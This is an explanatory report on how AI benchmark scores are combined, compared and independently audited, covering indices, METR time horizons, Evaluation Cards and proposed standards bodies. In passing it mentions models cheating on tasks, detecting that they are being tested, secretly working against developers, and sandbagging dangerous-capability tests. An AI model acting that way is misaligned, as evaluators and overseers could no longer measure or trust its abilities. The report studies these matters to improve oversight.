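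GSM8k and GSM1k come much closer to meeting the conditions, because Zhang and colleagues designed GSM1k to match GSM8k. But the two tests are interchangeable only for models that have not benefited from exposure to GSM8k. Two random halves of a large benchmark would also meet most of the conditions. When two developers report scores on unrelated programming tests, the scores fail the conditions of equal reliability and equity, and often the condition that both tests measure the same ability.

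### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis runs the same set of tests on every model and averages the results, so it doesn't need to link scores from different tests. Version 5.0 of its index, from October 2026, gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Individual tests each get between 5% and 15% of the total weight.

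This method is easier to follow than the ECI, and its scores do not depend on an assumed curve. But Artificial Analysis has to choose the weights, and the choice can decide which model leads. Suppose two models score as follows.

| | Knowledge work | Coding | Science | General | Average with equal weights | Average with 40% for coding and 20% for each other category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
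| Model M | 50 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Model N | 55 | 58 | 66 | 65 | 61.0 | 60.4 |

A test's influence on the ranking depends on its weight and also on how much the models' scores differ. If the leading models are within 2 points of each other on a test weighted at 15%, it can separate them by at most 0.3 index points. A test weighted at only 5% can separate them by a whole point if their scores on it differ by 20 points.

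Artificial Analysis replaces tests as they become saturated, which changes what its index measures. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 and 53 on version 4.3, both in September 2026. Astra ranked behind three Claude models in OpenAI's launch table, which used the older version, but tied for first place with Claude Fable 5.1 on version 4.3.

Version 5.0 changed the tests again. It uses 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam instead of the full test, and the 40 hardest problems from the physics benchmark CritPt. GPQA Diamond is now a legacy test. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That score can't be compared with Astra's 61 or 53. Unlike the ECI, the average doesn't correct for changes in difficulty, so Artificial Analysis has to run older models on the new tests.

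Fable's lead also depended on its effort setting. According to thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Fable 5.2 led at maximum effort, but the top models tied at 62 when it ran one level lower. Several of the tests have fewer than 150 tasks, so sampling error alone could give the index a standard error of up to about 1.5 points, which makes a 3-point lead only just large enough to be convincing.

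### METR's time horizon

METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person with the relevant skills. It runs a model on tasks of many lengths, most of them in software, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the curve the ECI uses, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. Because difficulty is based on human time, METR can place a new task on the scale without running several models on it.

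A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should complete half of all two-hour tasks. If b is 1, an 80% chance of success requires t/h to be 0.25, so the model's 80% horizon is 30 minutes. A reader who compared one developer's 50% horizon with another's 80% horizon would think the models were much further apart, or much closer, than they are. Two models can also rank in a different order on the two measures if one is more consistent on short tasks.

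A time horizon is easier to understand than an index score of 150, but it covers a narrower range of work. It also doesn't measure how long the model itself takes.

METR needs tasks that the model often fails in order to locate its horizon. If the model completes nearly all of them, the results show only that its horizon is longer than most of the tasks. In May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The two higher estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, one leaving out cheating runs and the other counting them as successes, were far above that limit. To raise the limit, METR has to create longer tasks and find out how long people take to complete them, which becomes very expensive when a task lasts for weeks.

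Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real jobs. He compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. One reason he gives is that benchmarks favour tasks a program can mark as right or wrong, whereas real work is messier. His argument is a strong objection to treating a 10-hour horizon as the ability to do 10 hours of someone's job, but a weaker objection to using horizons to rank models, because each model attempts the same kind of task.

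METR's results broadly agree with the ECI. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. If that still held, the current pace of 14 points a year would double the horizon about every four months. However, Epoch AI now includes METR's horizons among the index's 59 benchmarks, so the two measures are no longer independent.

### Diversity and stability

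A combined benchmark should include varied tasks, and its ranking should not change for trivial reasons. In 2024, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt showed that these two aims conflict. They compared benchmarks to elections in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Kenneth Arrow had proved that no method of combining voters' rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions at once. One condition is that the order of two candidates should not depend on which other candidates are running.

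HELM's mean win rate fails this condition. Suppose model P beats model Q on two of three tasks, so P leads with a win rate of 67% to Q's 33%. The tester then adds models R and S, and the order on each task is as follows.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | P | Q | R | S |
| Task 2 | P | Q | R | S |
| Task 3 | Q | R | S | P |

Model P beats all three other models on tasks 1 and 2 and none on task 3, so its win rate is still 67%. Model Q now beats two of the other three on tasks 1 and 2 and all three on task 3, so its win rate is 78%. Model Q now leads, although neither model's answers changed and both added models have lower win rates than P and Q.

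This could not have happened if model P had beaten model Q on every task. P would then have beaten Q and every model that Q beat, whichever other models were included. Similarly, if one model scores higher than another on every test, changing the weights cannot reverse the order of their averages. The ranking becomes fragile only when the order of the models differs between tasks, which is how Zhang and Hardt measured diversity. In 18 existing benchmarks, they found that the more diverse ones were more sensitive to irrelevant changes, whether they combined scores or rankings.

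A benchmark's creators could make its ranking more stable by choosing tasks that all favour the same models, but the extra tasks would then add little information beyond the first. Better statistics can reduce random error, but they cannot determine how many points of programming ability are worth one point of mathematical ability.

### Models with different strengths

Epoch AI publishes separate scores for some fields, calculated from the same benchmark difficulties and slopes as its general index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra had a general score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. A company choosing a programming assistant would pick Astra based on the general index and Fable 5.1 based on the software score,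 although the 3-point software gap is about the same as the margin of error on a leading model's general score.

In Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a mathematics score of 170 means a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a model with a general score of 170 would be expected to do. Epoch AI scales every field to match the general index, so the scores cannot show whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at programming. A field's score can be based on only two benchmarks, so chance can affect it a lot. Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks for cybersecurity because the general index contained almost none.

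Using one number per model, the formula still explained an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores in the original data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites a separate analysis of nearly the same data, which found that two underlying factors accounted for most of the differences. One was close to general capability. The other separated models that were strong at programming but weak at vision and mathematics, a pattern common among Claude models, from those with the opposite strengths. Two models at opposite ends of that second factor can have the same index score, so a buyer cannot tell from the score which is which.

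## Reporting standards, independent testers and public rules

Many of the problems described so far arise because developers choose the tests, run them and write up the results themselves. The proposed remedies differ in how much of this control they take away.

| Remedy | Who chooses the tests | Who runs them | What it mainly repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer | The developer | Hidden differences in settings, harness and budget |
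| Independent runs | Usually the developer | An outside tester | Actual differences in procedure |
| Common rules | An industry body or a government | The developer or an outside tester | Differences in the choice of test |

### Evaluation Cards and Every Eval Ever

Every Eval Ever is a shared format and public database for test results, led by researchers at IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere. According to IBM Research, each record shows who produced the result, which model they tested and through which service, what settings they used, and how to interpret the score. Contributors can add the model's answer to each question, which would let readers make paired comparisons. They can also leave fields blank. If two results conflict, the database keeps both, and nobody can delete a record or quietly overwrite it.

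Evaluation Cards present these records to readers. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, drew up a list of what a report should contain from 52 papers on evaluation practice, then interviewed testers, engineers and policy staff. Each card combines the results with information about the benchmark and the model, and covers four points:

- whether the record includes the basic settings that someone would need to repeat the test, such as the temperature and token limit;
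- how much of the benchmark's documentation is available;
- whether the developer or an outsider reported the score;
- whether several reports of the same score differ in their set-up or by more than 5%.

The cards also record exactly which test a score comes from. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to a result from Artificial Analysis on MATH-500, one version of that test. The cards do not award grades or rank developers by openness.

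Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting, 95.6% lacked the token limit and 93.9% lacked the temperature. In tests of agents, where the harness and budget matter most, no record included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run. The median benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation filled in.

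Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. But these figures cover only what was entered in the database, much of it from leaderboards. A token limit that a developer disclosed in a footnote would count as missing if nobody entered it. The survey therefore probably understates what developers disclose, but a reader who sees only a leaderboard score still lacks the settings.

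For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported results, so readers could seldom check one source against another. Where different organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. In the wider set of pairs with reports from several parties, only 7.2% exceeded the threshold. The threshold does not account for sampling error, and on a test as small as GPQA Diamond, two runs of the same model can differ by 5 points by chance.

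### What to publish and what to withhold

Canada's AI safety institute advises evaluators to report a test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. The advice appears in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry ministry, ISED.

The institute recommends openness by default, except for dangerous questions and answers, techniques for getting round safeguards, and enough test questions to guard against contamination. It warns that holding back a small part of the test may not be enough, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training. Evaluators can release different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as government institutes, and to the developer, which needs to know about a weakness to fix it.

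ISED describes the Canadian advice as consistent with NIST's draft guidance of January 2026, and points to a report template from NIST's AI centre. If developers followed such templates, readers would no longer have to search a launch post's footnotes for the test settings.

Disclosure reveals differences between tests but does not remove them. For example, careful readers of OpenAI's footnote on ARC-AGI-3 could see that GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol might not come from a fair comparison, but only ARC Prize's separate run showed how large the lead was in a shared harness.

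A full report on each published score also leaves out tests that a developer ran but did not publish. The developer could address this by registering its list of tests before running them. Evaluation Cards have a field for a link to such a commitment, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

### Independent runs of launch benchmarks

A proposal from 2026 would have independent organisations run every benchmark that a developer reports in a launch announcement or system card. The developer would give these organisations access to the model at least a week before release and tell them which tests to run. The organisations would use a standard harness and, if the developer wished, the developer's own, and would publish the scores from each harness on launch day.

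This would remove most of the differences in procedure, because the tester would use the same questions, number of attempts, marking and treatment of cheating for every developer. The second run would also allow for elicitation.

The proposal would do less to address the choice of tests, because the developer would still pick them. As the earlier example of choosing the best five tests out of 20 showed, much of a misleading lead can remain after an honest retest. To prevent this, the testers could require every model to take a core set of tests and let developers add others.

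Independent testers could also make developers' private tests more useful. For example, OpenAI could give a tester the 1,100 unpublished GDPval tasks, and the tester could run them on every developer's models without publishing the tasks. The results would no longer come from OpenAI alone. Statisticians would also have scores for the same models on both private and public tests, which they need to link the two.

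These organisations would take time to set up. The proposal suggests that, in the meantime, developers could agree on one method for each public benchmark, retest their current and older models, and publish the results in a joint report. This would cost less than a new testing body, but developers would still test their own models.

### Euro NCAP and audited accounts

Supporters of independent testing often point to other industries, such as carmaking, where Euro NCAP has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Manufacturers complained at first that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it within months. Participation is voluntary, but carmakers take part because good ratings help to sell cars. Euro NCAP revises its tests and warns that ratings from different periods are not comparable.

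The comparison with Euro NCAP's crash tests supports using one procedure for everyone, but it fits AI imperfectly. Euro NCAP decides which crashes to test, whereas the proposal lets developers choose much of what is tested. A car built to do well in a crash test should also protect people in a similar real crash, but a model trained for a benchmark's format may be no better at other work. A developer can also change a model after the test, so the tester needs a way to confirm that customers receive the version it tested. Arena asks developers to confirm this in writing, but their confirmation is hard to verify.

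Models may also detect that they are being tested. Car emissions tests have had a similar problem. In 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Standardisation made such software easier to write, because the test followed a fixed procedure that the software could detect.

AI testing could also work like financial auditing, in which a company prepares its own accounts and an auditor checks them against common rules. Developers would still run the tests, but an outsider would inspect the records and repeat some of the runs. Suppose a developer reports 30 results, three of which are wrong. An auditor who repeats five tests chosen at random has a 43% chance of picking at least one of the wrong results, and one who repeats ten has a 72% chance. A developer that doesn't know which tests the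 auditor will choose has a reason to report all of them carefully.

Accounting rules determine what a company must report, so it cannot omit its debts because they look bad. A similar rule for AI developers would address selective reporting. Rerunning the published tests does not, because it doesn't reveal the results a developer left out. Auditors depend on fees from the companies they check, and after a series of corporate scandals, the United States created a separate board in 2002 to oversee auditors. AI testers paid by developers would need similar supervision.

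### Cost, time and payment

IBM Research reports an estimate that reproducing the results in the Every Eval Ever database would cost up to $370,000. The estimate excludes agent tests, reasoning models and repeated runs, which need far more computing. ARC Prize's published costs for running GPT-6 Astra on one agent test, ARC-AGI-3, at six effort levels in two harnesses total about $359,000, almost as much as the estimate for the whole database.

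Testers could save money by agreeing on one or two effort settings and by sharing their results, which is one of the aims of Every Eval Ever. They could also use the second harness only for tests where tools make a large difference, since a multiple-choice test rarely needs two full runs.

A week may be too short for a large set of agent tests, especially if the model's interface is unreliable before launch. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators already often have little time and limited access and information, which can make their evaluations less rigorous. Developers may also keep changing a model until just before release, so an early test may describe a version that is never released.

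The proposal favours non-profit testers funded jointly by developers, governments and donors. No tester would depend on a single funder, and developers would have no seats on its board. This would reduce the financial pressure, but a tester that annoyed a developer could still lose access to that developer's next model. One commenter in the forum discussion *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* considers the fear of losing access a better criticism of evaluators than their personal ties to the companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) similarly describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and developers in the absence of uniform rules.

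### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, several developers backed a more intrusive arrangement, in which outside specialists, known as embedded evaluators, work inside the company. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for:

- evaluators that developers do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with them, and that are never paid according to their findings;
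- several evaluating organisations with different expertise, free to say where they disagree;
- publication of methods, findings and terms of access, with time-limited redactions only for reasons such as security and privacy;
- protection from lawsuits or loss of funding after an unflattering report;
- the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, except to customers' sensitive data.

Some existing testers would struggle to meet the condition on ownership and business ties. For example, Meta owns almost half of Scale AI. Gray Swan sells private testing to developers, though it is debatable whether this counts as "other" business.

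OpenAI has since signed agreements with four evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether selected models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. The evaluators can receive unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each evaluation needs.

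Such access can fix problems that an ordinary test run cannot, such as undetected cheating and refusals that hide a model's abilities. But none of the four assignments that ITPro describes involves rerunning OpenAI's launch benchmarks. The evaluators are also studying different questions, all at one company, so their reports will not show whether OpenAI's models are safer than Anthropic's unless someone applies the same methods to both.

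The Forum's request for several evaluators with different approaches is sensible for finding faults, since one may notice what another misses. Comparing developers is easier when the same evaluator runs the same test on each developer's models. Companies could meet both needs by giving every evaluator a small shared set of tests and letting each decide how to do the rest of its work.

Inside access also does not guarantee useful findings, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) indicates. An evaluator with full access to a company's systems may still run a poor test or publish too little for outsiders to judge the result. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond a test's specific settings. Better access lets evaluators choose more realistic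 settings, but they still have to show that the findings apply elsewhere.

### Joint tests and government evaluations

Government institutes have tried to standardise testing through NAAIMES, the international network mentioned earlier. In the network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. Later exercises covered more languages and agents. Such exercises can show how much results depend on the tester, because when two institutes give the same model the same questions, any difference in scores must come from their procedures or from chance. The exercises serve mainly to improve testing methods and do not rank developers' models.

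In the United States, NIST's CAISSI, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already tests some models before release. NIST's programme of July 2026 would add common data and scoring. The government's rules for the most capable models are much less open. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) writes that a secret framework determines which of these models companies may release. The group Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages of records through a legal request, but he writes that they revealed little. The government may treat every developer alike under this framework, but outsiders cannot check that it does, or compare the framework's findings with those of other tests.

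The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. The code also provides for outside evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means. Two companies could both meet that requirement while giving evaluators very different amounts of time and information. Developers report detailed results to the EU's AI Office, which may therefore be able to compare models in ways the public cannot.

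France announced a wider agreement on 9 November 2026. Governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, supported independent assessments covering malicious use and loss of control, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Non-sensitive results would go into a public directory, which would make them easier to find, but the scores would be comparable only if the tests matched. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties, and Japan's prime minister stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

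Australia announced a stricter plan the next day. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the government intends to require developers of the most advanced models to allow independent evaluation, with a new regulator and significant penalties. There is no draft law yet, and the government has not said which models the rules would cover. If each country wrote its own tests, the official scores could be no easier to compare than the developers' own.

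### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes an American standards body that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026. Developers would fund the body, and most of its board would be independent. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities. Once the tests had proved reliable, every leading-edge model would have to pass them before entering the American market, wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were public. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

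Hassabis modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American brokerage firms under government oversight. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the version with federal oversight had stalled by then because a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

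The three companies then continued without the government. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that they hoped to launch the Authority by the end of the year or early in 2027. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have announced a launch, although some websites describe the Authority as if it already exists.

According to 李's Chinese account of the report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself, or how it would divide that work with NIST's centre. No one had set out its enforcement powers either. An Authority that only certified auditors would make their work more consistent, but developers could still report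 different tests.

The plan also resembles FINRA less than it did in July. Government oversight gives the public some protection if FINRA favours the firms that pay for it. The version planned in September lacks that protection.

A separate White House agreement has firmer dates. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor for model safety by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Each company can set its own standards, so an auditor's approval may not mean the same thing for each company.

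### A common measure of capability

Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a more technical common rule. Developers would measure capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token in a text (lower is better). They would agree not to pass certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could better understand and monitor their models.

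Perplexity does not need a harness or an answer key, but developers would have to agree on how to calculate it. IBM Research found perplexity reported per token, per word and per byte in Every Eval Ever. If a model gives a text of N tokens a total probability P, then

perplexity per token = P^(−1/N)

Suppose two models give the same text the same probability, e^(−2000). One divides the text into 1,000 tokens and has a perplexity of e², or about 7.4. The other divides it into 1,250 tokens and has a perplexity of e^1.6, or about 5.0. The second appears better, although both predicted the text equally well. Measuring per byte removes this difference because the text has the same number of bytes for both models.

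The developers would also need a text that none of the models had seen in training, and someone to run the measurement. Many commercial interfaces do not reveal the necessary probabilities, so an outside tester would need special access. Even a correct value would not show which dangerous tasks a model can do, so it could supplement other tests but not replace them.

### Objections to common tests

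Critics of an industry body worry that established companies would write tests that suit their own models. The companies have made similar promises before. When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, Google's *Frontier Model Forum* announced that the new body would advance evaluations and benchmarks, yet the companies' launch tables in 2026 still used different procedures. An independent majority on the board and published reasons for choosing each test would help. Established companies also write many of the current tests, and a common test would at least put them and their competitors under the same conditions.

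Developers of open models could suffer more than others. 李 reports that the Authority's first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many open-model developers, although its standards might apply to them later. They could then face rules they had little part in writing. A flat testing fee would also burden small developers most. The Authority could give open-model developers seats before it sets the rules, and base the fee on revenue. Open models are the easiest to test independently, because anyone can download the weights, so leaving them out of a comparison would save little effort and remove useful results.

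Rules could also keep a weak test in use after researchers find its faults. Oxford Martin AIGI's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) notes that official bodies review international standards every few years. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after only five months, but a law that had named the benchmark in the meantime might still require it. The danger is greater for agents, since many existing evaluation practices are ill-suited to them, according to Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI*. ISED likewise warns that overly rigid reporting could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

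Lawmakers can avoid much of this by setting the procedure in law and letting a technical body choose the tests. The law could require independent runs, disclosure of settings and a new version number after every change. The technical body could then replace a faulty test within weeks and rerun older models on the new one.

A compulsory test would also become the main target of every developer's preparation. Testers can limit this by regularly replacing hidden questions and using several different tests instead of one. The ranking in the ImageNet replication may have held up because developers had prepared in similar ways. A compulsory test could also encourage similar preparation, which gives some hope that its ranking would hold up too.

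If a compulsory test measures dangerous abilities, developers will want low scores, so the tester has to elicit the model's full abilities itself and check for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Developers' own tests remain useful because staff who have worked with a model for months may know how to draw out abilities that a standard procedure misses. A regulator could require developers to share those methods with the independent tester and to report any internal result that suggests greater danger than the official score.
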